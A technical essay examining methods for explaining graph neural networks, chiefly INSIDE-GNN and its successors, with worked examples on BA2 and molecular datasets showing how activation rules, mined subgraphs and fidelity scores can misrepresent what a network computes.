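BA2 is the set of artificial graphs on which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested INSIDE-GNN. Each of its 1,000 graphs is a random base graph with either a house or a five-node cycle attached. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes the attachment point as a random node of the base graph. The task is to say which structure is present.

For the house class, the mining found a set of embedding components whose nodes almost perfectly fit one description. They have degree 2, lie in no triangle and have one neighbour that lies in a triangle. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues conclude that these components capture a node of the house's floor. Two of the three conditions involve triangles, so we should check whether the network needs to detect triangles to pick out this node.

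We can compare the floor node with a node from the five-node cycle, choosing one that is next to the cycle's attachment to the base. The paper doesn't specify which node of the house connects to the base, so we assume it is the tip of the roof. The tip and the tops of the two walls then have degree 3, and both floor nodes have degree 2. In the cycle, the attached node has degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. All nodes start with the same colour because BA2 has no node labels.

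| Round | Floor node of the house | Cycle node next to the attached node | Same colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting colour | Starting colour | Yes |
| 1 | Two neighbours | Two neighbours | Yes |
| 2 | Neighbours of degree 2 and 3 | Neighbours of degree 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Its degree-2 neighbour has neighbours of degree 2 and 3 | Its degree-2 neighbour has neighbours of degree 2 and 2 | No |

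They separate in the third round because the floor is a run of two degree-2 nodes between nodes of degree 3, while the cycle has a run of four. This difference can be described without triangles.

The round in which a floor node separates depends on where the house is attached. If the link is at the top of one wall, the floor node under the other wall also separates in the third round, but the one directly below the link separates in the second because it has a neighbour of degree 4. If the link is at one end of the floor, the other end separates in the second round because it has two neighbours of degree 3.

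The experiment used a three-layer GCN, which can be a round ahead. To check this, we can start every node at 1, leave out the learned weights and assume that the cycle's attachment point in the base has two other neighbours. With the roof attached, the floor node and the cycle node both have the value 0.955 after the first layer. After the second, the floor node has 0.937 and the cycle node 0.963. The GCN can therefore separate them at layer 2, one layer before its last.

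We can also build a graph in which the rule would hold without any triangles. We take two copies of a house graph, remove the edge between the two wall tops in each, and join the left wall top of each copy to the right wall top of the other. Every node keeps the same degree and the same kinds of neighbours, so its embedding is unchanged at every layer, and the mined components are still positive at the same floor nodes. But neither house now contains a triangle. The base graphs don't contain any either if they are trees, which the dataset's averages suggest. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) gives these averages as 25 nodes and 25.48 edges. A 20-node tree with 19 edges, plus one connecting edge and five or six edges for the cycle or house, would average 25.5 edges.

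A description that mentions triangles may therefore reflect a pattern of degrees. INSIDE-GNN's numerical descriptions combine measures such as degree and triangle count with their sums and averages over a node's neighbours. None of the degree measures separates our two nodes, which both have degree 2 and a total of 7 when we add their neighbours' degrees to their own. That total is part of the description that the mining found for nodes of the cycle. The two nodes differ in the degrees found two steps away, but no measure covers these, so the search has to use a different measure to separate the nodes. Triangle count is a very accurate one because the roof is the only triangle in a house graph.

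The description still helps a reader find the nodes, but it would mislead someone who used it to predict the effect of adding an edge that closes a triangle elsewhere in the graph, because the network responds to the resulting change in node degrees.

High accuracy on BA2 does not show what a network uses either. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports 100% test accuracy for a three-layer summing network that starts every node at 1. But if the base graphs are all 20-node trees, a house graph has one more edge than a cycle graph, so its degrees add up to 52 rather than 50. A summing network can compute that total after one layer. The reported average is slightly below 25.5 edges, so there must be exceptions, but this shortcut could classify most of the dataset without locating the house.

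Work on other datasets suggests that degree patterns are common. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2023), Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues searched for simple logical descriptions of single embedding components. In a network that sorts films into action and romance from graphs of who acted with whom, degree alone described many components perfectly. For example, one component was positive at nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards action, while another was positive at nodes with at most five and counted towards romance.

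In a network trained on mutagenic compounds, they also found components they call carbon ring detectors. The network was a standard one, so by the argument above it can't detect rings as such. A component that responds to carbon atoms with two or three carbon neighbours, each with similar surroundings, would look like a ring detector in molecules where such atoms are nearly always in rings.

### How strongly distant nodes count

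Colour refinement gives two nodes either the same colour or different colours, so it doesn't measure how far apart their embeddings are. Two nodes with different colours can have embeddings that differ by 0.026, as in the GCN calculation above, or by much less. We therefore also want to know how much each part of the ego-graph contributes to a node's embedding.

Xu and colleagues measured this with derivatives. The influence of node $u$ on node $v$ is the total size of the changes in $v$'s embedding when we slightly change each of $u$'s input features, as a share of the total for all nodes:

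$$I_v(u) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \left| \partial h_{v,i}^{\ell} / \partial h_{u,j}^{0} \right|}{\sum_{w} \sum_{i,j} \left| \partial h_{v,i}^{\ell} / \partial h_{w,j}^{0} \right|}$$

Here $i$ runs over the components of the embedding and $j$ over the input features. For a GCN that averages over a node and its neighbours, the paper shows that $u$'s expected share of the influence on $v$ equals the probability that a random walk of $\ell$ steps from $v$ ends at $u$. Each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours. The proof assumes that ReLU lets every path of messages through with the same probability. A trained network may not satisfy this, although the paper's maps of influence in trained GCNs looked much like the random-walk ones.

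With two layers, the walk from atom A in the ether has a 30.6% probability of ending at each of A, B and C, and 8.3% for the oxygen. The oxygen's probability is low because only one path reaches it, and that path passes through C, which has the most neighbours.

The same number of layers can spread influence much further in some parts of a graph than in others. Xu and colleagues note that in a densely connected core, a random walk spreads almost evenly over all the nodes after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a tree-like part, the walk stays near its start for much longer. An embedding at layer 3 may therefore depend mostly on a handful of nodes in one part of the graph and on nearly the whole graph in another.

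In a tree, the number of nodes within the radius still grows quickly, which leads to over-squashing. If every node has three neighbours, five layers bring in 94 nodes, and a network like the one in the BA2 experiment has to compress any information it uses from them into 20 numbers. By the random-walk estimate, each of the 48 outermost nodes has about 0.1% of the influence, and together they have less than 5%.

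Bottlenecks make this worse. If all information from one half of a graph has to pass through a single node, that node's embedding limits how much can reach the other half. Miglior and colleagues built graphs with such bottlenecks, including long lines and trees with heavily connected hubs. Their tasks require information from 17 to 40 edges away.

### The range of trained networks

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, turned influence into a single figure for each node, the average distance of the nodes that influence it:

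$$\hat{\rho}_v = \sum_{u} I_v(u)\, d(v,u)$$

Here $d(v,u)$ is the distance between the two nodes, such as the number of edges on the shortest path. For atom A with two layers, the random-walk shares give a range of 0.78, well below the radius of 2, because A's influence on itself counts as distance zero.

The paper first checked the measure on a task whose range was known. The networks had to reproduce five rounds of averaging on a line of nodes, which needs information from up to five edges away but has a range of only 1.33. During training, the range of the deeper networks approached 1.33. Networks with too few layers stayed below it and made larger errors.

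It then measured networks trained on real data. In VOCSuperpixels, an image dataset, each node is a small region of an image that the network has to label. Message-passing networks trained on this dataset settled at a range of about two to three edges, and networks with global attention at about ten. The longer-range networks also performed better. On two datasets of peptides (short chains of amino acids), message-passing networks stayed at a range of about one edge throughout training. Global attention gave a longer range but worse predictions, so these tasks seem to need mainly local information, although researchers had adopted them as tests of long-range ability.

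In a late layer of a network like the peptide ones, the embeddings probably respond mostly to what is close to the centre, so an explanation subgraph that fills the whole radius is somewhat suspect. But the range is an average, so a range of one edge could come from influence entirely at distance one, or from half at the centre and half at distance two.

A task may also depend on a smaller radius than its number of steps suggests. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (Wang, Luo and Wang, 2026) defines a task's effective dependency radius as the smallest radius from which the best possible predictor stays within a chosen error. In one of its examples, every node on a ring repeatedly takes a share $\alpha$ of its neighbours' average and a share $1-\alpha$ of its own original input. With random inputs of variance 1, the steps after step $k$ change the result by at most $\alpha^{2k}$ in mean squared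 terms. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, that is about 0.001 after five steps. A hundred steps would carry information a hundred edges on a large enough ring, but five steps give nearly the same result. The effective radius is a property of the task, so a network trained on that task could still pick up irrelevant signals from further away.

### Reading a small derivative

A derivative describes the effect of small changes around one input. If it stays small for every value a feature can plausibly take, changing that feature can't affect the embedding much, but a larger change may still matter if we know only that the derivative is small at one input. For example, suppose a component of the embedding equals the number of neighbouring oxygens minus 1.5, or zero if that is negative. At an atom with one oxygen neighbour, the component and its derivative are both zero, yet turning a second neighbour into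 an oxygen raises the component to 0.5.

The size of an atom's influence is also a poor guide to its importance for the prediction. The oxygen in the ether has only 8.3% of the influence on atom A, but the classifier uses only A's second number, which is above zero only because of the oxygen. The carbons have most of the influence, but much of it is on the first number. Adding up the absolute changes over all components counts changes to both numbers equally.

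The derivative at one node also doesn't show how the network combines several nodes. For predictions about whole graphs, Bamberger and colleagues define a separate measure based on second derivatives, which show how the effect of one node's features depends on another's. For the peptide networks, they instead measured the range of the embeddings before the readout, partly because second derivatives take a lot of computation, but mainly because the later steps are standard across models and they wanted to see what the layers before the readout contribute. Those figures leave out any combining that happens later, such as when a classifier responds to two oxygens far apart in a chain.

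Feature derivatives are the wrong tool for BA2. Every node has the same constant input, so the derivative measures the response to a change that never occurs in the data. A house graph and a cycle graph differ only in their edges, so we have to change the edges to find out how the network responds to those differences.

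## Mining a candidate subgraph from ego-graphs at one layer

INSIDE-GNN first finds embedding components that are positive together, then searches the ego-graphs around the nodes where this happens. The first stage uses the network's embeddings and predictions. The second uses only the graphs and a list of nodes from the first, without running the network.

### Activation rules

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues run every graph through the trained network and build an activation matrix for a chosen layer. The matrix has a row for every node of every graph and a column for every embedding component. An entry is 1 if the component is positive at that node and 0 otherwise. For BA2, each layer's matrix has about 25,000 rows and 20 columns. In the ether, the oxygen's embedding after layer 2 is (0, 3), which becomes (0, 1). Atom A's is (7, 1), which becomes (1, 1), so the matrix does not record that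 A's first component was seven times its second.

An activation rule, written $S \to c$, pairs a set $S$ of components with a class $c$. A node activates the rule if every component in $S$ is positive at that node, regardless of the other components' values. The rule's support is the set of graphs that have at least one activating node and that the network assigns to class $c$, whether or not that prediction is correct.

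Twenty components form more than a million possible sets, many of them nearly identical, so the method needs a score. It starts from a background model, a table of probabilities $P(v,k)$ that component $k$ is positive at node $v$. At first the model contains only two kinds of fact: how many components are positive at each node, and at how many nodes each component is positive. Many tables of probabilities fit those totals, and the method takes the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. A rule is informative if its components are positive together where the background model makes that unlikely:

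$$IC(S \to c) = \sum_{G \in \mathrm{Supp}(S \to c)} \ \max_{v}\ \Big( -\sum_{k \in S} \log_2 P(v,k) \Big)$$

The maximum is over the activating nodes of graph $G$, so each graph counts once, through its most surprising node. The method divides this total by a description length, $0.6\,|S| + 1$, which favours short rules. It then subtracts the same ratio for graphs of the other class, with weights that stop the larger class from dominating.

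In the paper's small example, a rule with two components has activating nodes in two graphs, both in class 1. The background probabilities are 0.72 and 0.34 in one graph and 0.99 and 0.47 in the other, which gives 3.13 bits. Dividing this by the description length of 2.2 gives a ratio of 1.42. No graph of the other class has an activating node, so there is nothing to subtract.

After finding the best rule, the search sets $P(v,k)$ to 1 for the rule's components at its activating nodes. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the same rule would score zero, and a longer rule that contains it would score at those nodes only for its extra components. The search repeats until it has ten rules for that layer and class, or until no remaining rule scores above 10. A three-layer network with two classes therefore has at most 60 rules. The search took three minutes on BA2 and 59 hours on DD, a dataset of proteins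 whose graphs average 268 nodes.

One rule for BA2, with six components, had activating nodes in 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and in 16 that it classified as cycles. Another, with ten components, had them in 506 cycle graphs but also in 137 house graphs. These associations are strong, but the score uses the network's output only to sort the graphs into two classes. It doesn't measure what later layers do with the components, so a rule can rank first even if those layers don't use any of them.

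### When a positive component matters

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues justify the activation matrix by arguing that positive components are "combined by the neural network in a path leading to the decision". This is a sensible starting point, because a component that equals zero adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums. But the next layer may give a positive component a weight close to zero, as the ether's classifier does with the first number, or a negative weight, in which case the component counts against the predicted class.

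A component can also decide the outcome by being zero. When propane, a chain of three carbons, goes through the same two layers as the ether, the carbons' embeddings are (5, 0), (7, 0) and (5, 0). They sum to a readout of (17, 0), and the classifier outputs "inactive" because the second component is zero. The only rule that propane can support uses the first component, which the classifier doesn't use. A rule made of positive components can't express the missing activation that determines the output.

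Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest adding absent activations in future work. Kamal, Vincent and colleagues tried this in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* by allowing rules to require that some components not be positive. They also replaced the exhaustive search with faster approximate ones. They could not conclude from their experiments that the extra conditions helped.

### Searching the ego-graphs

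A rule is a list of component numbers, which means nothing to a chemist. To describe it, INSIDE-GNN takes the ego-graph around every activating node as a positive example, with the layer number as the radius, and compares these with negative examples. It then searches with gSpan, an algorithm for mining frequent subgraphs, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues modified to rank candidates by weighted relative accuracy. If $D$ is the set of all examples, $D^{+}$ the positive ones, and $\mathrm{Supp}(M, X)$ the examples in $X$ that contain the subgraph $M$, the score is

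$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(M) = \frac{|\mathrm{Supp}(M, D)|}{|D|}\left(\frac{|\mathrm{Supp}(M, D^{+})|}{|\mathrm{Supp}(M, D)|} - \frac{|D^{+}|}{|D|}\right)$$

The first factor is the share of examples that contain the subgraph. The bracket is the share of those that are positive, minus the share of positives overall. A subgraph therefore scores well if it is both common and concentrated among the positives. With a little algebra, the same score becomes

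$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(M) = p\,(1-p)\,(t - f)$$

where $p$ is the share of positives, $t$ is the share of positives that contain the subgraph and $f$ is the share of negatives that do. This is the covariance between containing the subgraph and being a positive example. It can't exceed 0.25, which requires equal numbers of positives and negatives and a perfect split. It can't fall below −0.25 either, although the paper gives −1 as the lower limit.

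Suppose we have 1,000 examples, 500 of them positive. Two motifs, A and B (nothing to do with the ether's atoms), always occur together, in 400 positives and 100 negatives. For each motif,

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = \frac{500}{1000}\left(\frac{400}{500} - \frac{500}{1000}\right) = 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$$

Suppose the model responds only to A. Removing A from a positive example would switch off the rule's components, and removing B would change nothing. The scores would still be 0.15 because the formula contains only counts, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

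The search can even return B, the motif the model doesn't use. If B were missing from 20 of the 100 negatives, it would occur in 480 examples and score 0.16, which would rank it above A. This could happen if the model needs A together with some third feature and B happens to occur with that feature.

Ties like the one between A and B are common in molecules because fragments contain smaller fragments. If every nitro group in a dataset is attached to a carbon, the nitro group alone and the nitro group with its carbon occur in the same places in any ego-graph large enough to hold both. They get the same score, so the counts can't show whether the carbon matters.

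### Ego-graphs compared with whole graphs

The choice of negative examples can also change the ranking. The paper on INSIDE-GNN describes the negatives as whole graphs in which no node activates the rule, while the positives are ego-graphs. A molecule in the Mutagen dataset has 30 atoms on average, but the ego-graph of radius 1 around a carbon atom has at most five, so a common fragment has many more chances to appear in a whole molecule than in an ego-graph.

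Suppose that a fragment occurs in 60% of the ego-graphs around activating nodes and in 20% of those around other nodes. With equal numbers of each, it would score 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10. If the negatives are instead whole molecules, each with ten separate places where the fragment has a 20% chance of occurring, then 89% of them contain it and the score drops to −0.07. The search would then discard the fragment, even though it is three times as common around activating nodes as around other nodes.

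This bias works against common fragments, so one that still scores well is rare in molecules without activating nodes. The comparison also favours some fragments, because its examples leave out inactive nodes in molecules that have an activating node. The score therefore does not penalize a fragment that surrounds every atom of such a molecule, activating or not. At best, the score shows which fragments distinguish molecules that activate the rule. Finding what distinguishes the activating atoms from their neighbours requires a different comparison.

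Each activating node also counts as a separate example. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found that a rule usually has several activating nodes in a graph, especially at layer 1. At deeper layers, the ego-graphs of nearby nodes overlap heavily. Their search required a subgraph to occur at least ten times, but counted this way, all ten occurrences could come from one molecule.

The two later papers on DISCERN, a successor to INSIDE-GNN, describe the same kind of mining, but the negatives are ego-graphs around nodes that do not activate the rule. This choice fits the formula better. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which comparison the code makes, because the same fragment can score 0.10 in one and −0.07 in the other.

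### What the decision trees show

To test how much of the network's behaviour the rules retain, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted the nodes in each graph that activate each rule. They then trained a decision tree, a simple model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the network's output from those counts. On held-out graphs, the tree's predictions matched the network's output 98% of the time for BA2, 96% for AIDS (activity against HIV), 89% for BBBP (whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier) and 87% for Mutagen.

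In AIDS, 80% of the graphs belong to one class, so always guessing that class would agree with an accurate network about 80% of the time. In Mutagen, only 55% of the graphs are in the larger class, so 87% is a bigger gain over guessing.

The result supports the claim that the first stage keeps most of the information needed to predict the output, even though it reduces the embeddings to ones and zeros and keeps at most 60 sets of components. It doesn't show that the network uses those particular sets. A tree trained on randomly chosen sets of the same sizes would be a useful comparison, since hidden layers of a trained classifier tend to carry information about the class in many places. The tree's inputs also come from inside the network rather than from the mined subgraphs, so the 87% on Mutagen doesn't measure the accuracy of the fragments that a chemist would read.

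### What the deletion tests covered

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also tested whether the rules point to parts of the input that matter to the prediction. They built several kinds of mask, each of which selects part of a graph. The simplest contains the activating nodes and their edges. Others contain the whole ego-graphs, weight edges by their distance from the activating nodes, or keep only the five or ten edges with the highest weights. A good mask has high fidelity, meaning that the prediction changes a lot when the selected part is deleted, and low infidelity, meaning that it changes little when only that part remains.

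Averaged over the six datasets, INSIDE-GNN's fidelity, measured by predicted probability, was 231% higher than the best older explainer's. The gain does not come only from larger masks, because INSIDE-GNN also beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer (which trains a single model to produce masks for many graphs) when all three used the same small number of edges.

In the longer of the two DISCERN papers, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues repeat the comparison and give figures for the simplest mask. The table converts the sparsity scores into the share of the graph that the mask covers.

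| Dataset | Mask | Fidelity | Infidelity | Share of graph in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | Activation rule | 0.582 | 0.237 | 27% |
| Mutagen | GNNExplainer | 0.177 | 0.140 | 50% |
| AIDS | Activation rule | 0.175 | 0.767 | 10% |
| AIDS | GNNExplainer | 0.036 | 0.036 | 50% |
| BA2 | Activation rule | 0.342 | 0.000 | 99.8% |
| BA2 | GNNExplainer | 0.093 | 0.223 | 20% |

The results are most favourable on Mutagen, where deleting about a quarter of the molecule lowers the predicted probability by 0.58 on average. On AIDS, keeping only the atoms in the mask lowers it by 0.77, so those atoms alone do not produce the prediction. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute this to using one rule at a time and expect combinations of rules to do better. The perfect infidelity score on BA2 is almost uninformative because the mask covers nearly the whole graph.

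Mask size generally has a large effect on fidelity and infidelity. Kamal and colleagues found rules for the AIDS dataset by exhaustive search and by a faster approximate search. Masks from the exhaustive search covered 12% of the graph, with a fidelity of 0.18 and an infidelity of 0.77. Masks from the approximate search covered 73%, with a fidelity of 0.79 and an infidelity of 0.07.

The way Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose masks also raises INSIDE-GNN's fidelity. For each type of mask, they selected the rule that gave the highest fidelity, then reported that fidelity. If a graph has 20 available masks and each has an independent 10% chance of changing the prediction, the best one has an 88% chance of changing it. Real masks overlap, so the actual advantage must be smaller, but a fair comparison would let every method try the same number of masks. GNNExplainer has an advantage on infidelity,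 because it optimises its masks to preserve the prediction.

These tests deleted or kept the surroundings of activating nodes, but they never deleted a subgraph mined in the second stage. The only evidence that those subgraphs show what a layer computes is their weighted relative accuracy, which measures association. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that because the mining step doesn't query the model, nothing guarantees that the subgraph it returns produces the activations in the rule.

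### The mutagenic fragments

The mined subgraphs look convincing. For Mutagen, they include a nitrogen with two hydrogens, which is part of an aromatic amine, a nitrogen with two oxygens, which is a nitro group, and a piece of six carbons that belongs to larger ring systems. Chemists know all of these as toxicophores (structures associated with toxicity) or parts of them. The subgraphs are also realistic, because the search can only return ones that occur in the data. XGNN, which generates graphs to maximise a class score, produced 40 graphs for the same dataset, and only one of them occurred in any of the dataset's molecules.

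But this makes them plausible rather than faithful, as with the nitro groups that GNNExplainer picks out. The network classifies 79% of the test molecules correctly, so any fragment that is correlated with mutagenicity in the data will tend to be correlated with the network's predictions too, and with rules that the method selected for that class.

Several rules had the same subgraph as their best description. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network may contain redundant components, that the rules may describe the same fragment from different central atoms, or that subgraphs may be too coarse to distinguish the rules. In the last case, the shared subgraph omits whatever makes the rules different.

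Their summary also shows only fragments with a score above 0.1. The highest possible score is $p(1-p)$, so a rule whose activating nodes make up less than 11% of the examples can't reach 0.1, even with a perfect description. The summary would therefore omit a structure that only a few nodes detect, even if they detect it very precisely.

### Building a graph that fits the rule

DISCERN replaces the mining step with a search that does query the network. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues look for a subgraph whose presence triggers the rule. They build a graph one edge at a time with Monte Carlo tree search, which completes partial graphs at random and returns to the ones whose completions scored well. They score each completed graph by running it through the network and comparing the central node's embedding with the rule. The score also includes a measure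 of realism, based on how often two types of atom share a bond in the data.

To compare methods, they treated each rule as a vector of ones and zeros and measured its distance from the embedding that each method's graph produced. A smaller distance meant a better fit.

| Source of the graph | AIDS | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 4.60 | 4.37 | 4.13 |
| Mining by weighted relative accuracy | 3.69 | 3.82 | 4.17 |
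| DISCERN, cosine version | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.39 |

This is the most direct evidence on the mined subgraphs, and it is mixed. They fit the rules better than random graphs on AIDS and BBBP, but slightly worse on Mutagen, where the fragments made the most chemical sense. In the longer paper, however, the mined subgraphs beat random ones on Mutagen, by 3.90 to 4.63, so the result depends on the details of the experiment. Mined fragments are also at a disadvantage because they go into the network without the rest of their molecule.

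The distance is an awkward measure of whether a rule is active. Some of the reported values are above 4.47, the largest possible distance if every component were capped at 1, so the embeddings must be uncapped. An embedding could then have 3 in every component of the rule and 0 elsewhere. It would activate the rule but be twice as far from it as an all-zero embedding, which doesn't activate it. How often the generated graph's central node activates the rule would be a simpler measure.

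A graph that activates a rule is also only one of the graphs that can. For one rule associated with mutagenicity, three versions of DISCERN's score led to three different results: part of an amine group, ammonia, and a vinylidene group, which has two carbons and no nitrogen. For another rule, the search produced a hydrogen atom with two bonds. If all three graphs activate the first rule, none of them alone describes what it detects, and the data may contain a different graph that also activates it and is far more common.

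DISCERN adds a deletion test of the subgraph itself. In the longer paper, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues located the generated graphs in real molecules and used them as masks. For each molecule, they again chose the generated graph with the best combination of fidelity and infidelity. On Mutagen, fidelity was between 0.32 and 0.37, depending on the version, about twice GNNExplainer's 0.18 but well below the 0.58 of the masks around activating nodes. On AIDS, it was between 0.03 and 0.05, close to GNNExplainer's 0.04.

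Kamal and colleagues start from a real graph instead. They collect the graphs that support a rule and find the median, the graph with the smallest average distance to the others. They measure distance with optimal transport, which matches the nodes of two graphs so that their features and the distances between nodes within each graph are as similar as possible, then adds up the differences that remain. The median supports the rule because it is chosen from graphs that do, but it usually contains irrelevant parts. They therefore remove one node at a time, always the one whose removal brings the embedding closest to the rule, until no removal brings it closer.

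For one AIDS rule, pruning raised the cosine similarity from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. The discarded atoms therefore weren't needed to reach that similarity, but the rule may not detect five-membered rings specifically. As with the rings in the previous section, a ring of ten atoms that repeats the same sequence of elements twice would get the same score.

### Keeping the nodes that match a pattern

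Raj and Mileo's *ActiMine-GNN* simplifies the first stage. It replaces the information score with a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together, keeps up to 100 patterns of components per layer, and trains a decision tree with at most four splits per path. It also allows a nonzero threshold for calling a component active, to handle very small positive values. A mask then marks the nodes that match the patterns in the tree's rule.

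Raj and Mileo measure fidelity as the share of graphs that stay in the same class when only the mask is kept. At layer 2 it was 94% on BA2, 91% on AIDS and 88% on BBBP, with masks containing 15–18% of the nodes. These scores are much higher than GNNExplainer's 38%, 49% and 50%, but each method used its own mask size, and Raj and Mileo chose the type of mask that gave the highest fidelity for each graph. On AIDS, a network that assigned every small fragment to the larger class would already score about 80%.

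The paper also treats these results as evidence that the marked nodes are necessary, but they don't show this. It defines infidelity as one minus fidelity, so the 6% infidelity on BA2 is the share of graphs that failed the keep test, and doesn't measure what happens when the marked nodes are deleted. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, the prediction stays the same whether we keep only one group or delete only that group.

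The paper does describe one deletion, in which removing a node from a five-node cycle changes the prediction to "house". It reports this change in 94% of the graphs where the rule applies, and calls that fidelity too. The same number can't be the result of both tests unless each was measured separately. ActiMine-GNN therefore adds evidence that the nodes matching its patterns are often sufficient, but it doesn't identify a recurring subgraph that we could test.

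### Scoring the subgraphs that people read

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap, in how methods that explain a whole network with logical rules are evaluated. These methods often measure fidelity on hidden concepts, then choose a subgraph to represent each concept for the reader, so the score doesn't measure the fidelity of the subgraphs the reader sees. INSIDE-GNN's decision trees have the same limitation, since they count activating nodes while the reader sees fragments.

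LogicXGNN describes each node by the shape of its ego-graph and by which of a few embedding components exceed a learned threshold. A decision tree combines these descriptions into rules for each class, and further trees translate them into conditions on the input, such as the type of the central atom. Geng and colleagues measure data-grounded fidelity, the percentage of test graphs on which the predictions of the rules, in their final form as subgraphs, match the network's, with each class weighted equally. LogicXGNN reached 81% on Mutagenicity and 85% on BBBP, while GraphTrail, an earlier rule-based method, reached 66% and 50%. A rule that always predicts the same class would score 50%.

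The measure improves on scores for hidden concepts, but it can still rate a poor explanation too highly. In Geng and colleagues' GraphTrail example for Mutagenicity, none of the subgraphs is chemically valid or occurs in the dataset. GraphTrail's fidelity on hidden concepts was also 66%, so scoring the final subgraphs instead barely changed the figure. When the subgraphs match nothing, every molecule is assigned the default class, which agrees with the network's prediction for many of them. The paper therefore also reports how many explanation subgraphs correspond to real fragments, and for LogicXGNN all of them did.

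LogicXGNN's subgraphs may also be more specific than what the network can distinguish. Geng and colleagues identify shapes by running colour refinement within each ego-graph. This separates a node in a triangle from one in a six-node ring, which a standard network can't do, although they argue that their method matches what such a network can distinguish. A rule can therefore specify a triangle when the network responds only to a node with two neighbours.

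Agreement with the network's output also doesn't distinguish A from B. Suppose the 500 positives in the earlier example are the graphs that the network puts in one class. The rule "positive if the graph contains A" agrees with the network on 400 positives and 400 negatives, or 80% of the cases. The same rule with B agrees on the same 800 graphs. To find out which motif the network uses, we have to change one and leave the other in place.

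## Deleting and keeping the subgraph to see whether the prediction changes

The simplest way to change a motif is to delete it and run the network again. We can also delete everything else and run the network on the motif alone. Both tests are easy to run, and neither requires access to the hidden layers. The results are harder to interpret, because deleting a structure that the model uses can leave the prediction unchanged, and a subgraph full of irrelevant edges can pass both tests.

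### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation subgraph is sufficient if the output stays the same when we change the rest of the graph. It is necessary if the output changes when we change the subgraph and leave the rest alone. Azzolin and colleagues call a subgraph strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the output, strictly necessary if every change to the subgraph changes it, and strictly faithful if both conditions hold.

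Nobody can try every change, so researchers choose some changes and average their effects:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\left[\Delta(G, G')\right] \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\left[\Delta(G, G')\right]$$

$R$ is the explanation subgraph and $C$ is the rest of the graph $G$. The altered graphs $G'$ come from $p_R$, which leaves $R$ intact, or from $p_C$, which leaves $C$ intact. $\Delta$ measures how far the output on $G'$ is from the output on $G$. For a good explanation, $\Delta$ is low under $p_R$ and high under $p_C$.

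The most common measures, fidelity-minus and fidelity-plus, use a single altered graph each. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EiG-Search*, define them as

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \phi(G)_y - \phi(R)_y \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \phi(G)_y - \phi(G \setminus R)_y$$

where $y$ is the class that the network predicts for the full graph and $\phi(\cdot)_y$ is the probability it gives to that class. Fidelity-minus is the drop when we keep only the subgraph, and fidelity-plus is the drop when we delete it. They are the "infidelity" and "fidelity" of the INSIDE-GNN experiments.

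### What the two numbers tell us

Suppose a network predicts a 0.90 probability that a molecule is mutagenic. It predicts 0.85 for the explanation subgraph alone and 0.30 for the molecule with that subgraph deleted. Fidelity-minus is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and fidelity-plus is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

The score of 0.05 shows that the subgraph produces nearly the same prediction by itself. It doesn't show that the rest of the molecule is irrelevant, because we have only tried removing all of it at once. Replacing a distant atom with another element might still reverse the prediction. The score also doesn't show that every part of the subgraph matters, since the whole molecule would get a perfect score of 0.

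The 0.60 shows that removing the subgraph from this molecule makes a large difference. The difference could come from one bond out of ten, or partly from the leftover graph being unlike anything in the training data. Neither number shows which layer responds to the subgraph.

Other combinations point to other explanations for the prediction. In each row below, the full graph gets 0.90.

| Subgraph alone | Graph without it | Fidelity-minus | Fidelity-plus | Possible cause |
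|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | The prediction depends mainly on the subgraph |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | The rest contains something else that is also enough |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The subgraph works only together with something outside it |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.02 | The prediction depends on something else |

The carbon chain with two distant oxygens is an example of the third row, since its classifier outputs "active" only when both oxygens are present. If we keep only one oxygen and its surroundings, the classifier outputs "inactive". It also outputs "inactive" if we delete that oxygen and keep the other.

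Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity into one faithfulness score. They rescale each to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better, then take the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. Our example gets 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.45 for necessity, which combine to 0.61.

Some papers count changed labels instead of measuring probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, our subgraph has a perfect score on both tests, because the label stays the same when we keep only the subgraph (0.85) and changes when we delete it (0.30). A subgraph with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on these tests would have the same score.

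The sign of the difference matters too. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that GNNExplainer's objective maximizes the probability of the predicted class, whatever it was on the full graph. Suppose the network gives that class a probability of 0.60 on the full graph and 0.99 on the subgraph. Fidelity-minus is then −0.39, which counts as better than 0 if lower is always better. But the subgraph misrepresents the model, because it turns a doubtful prediction into a near-certain one. Azzolin and colleagues use the absolute difference, which is 0.39 here and counts against the explanation.

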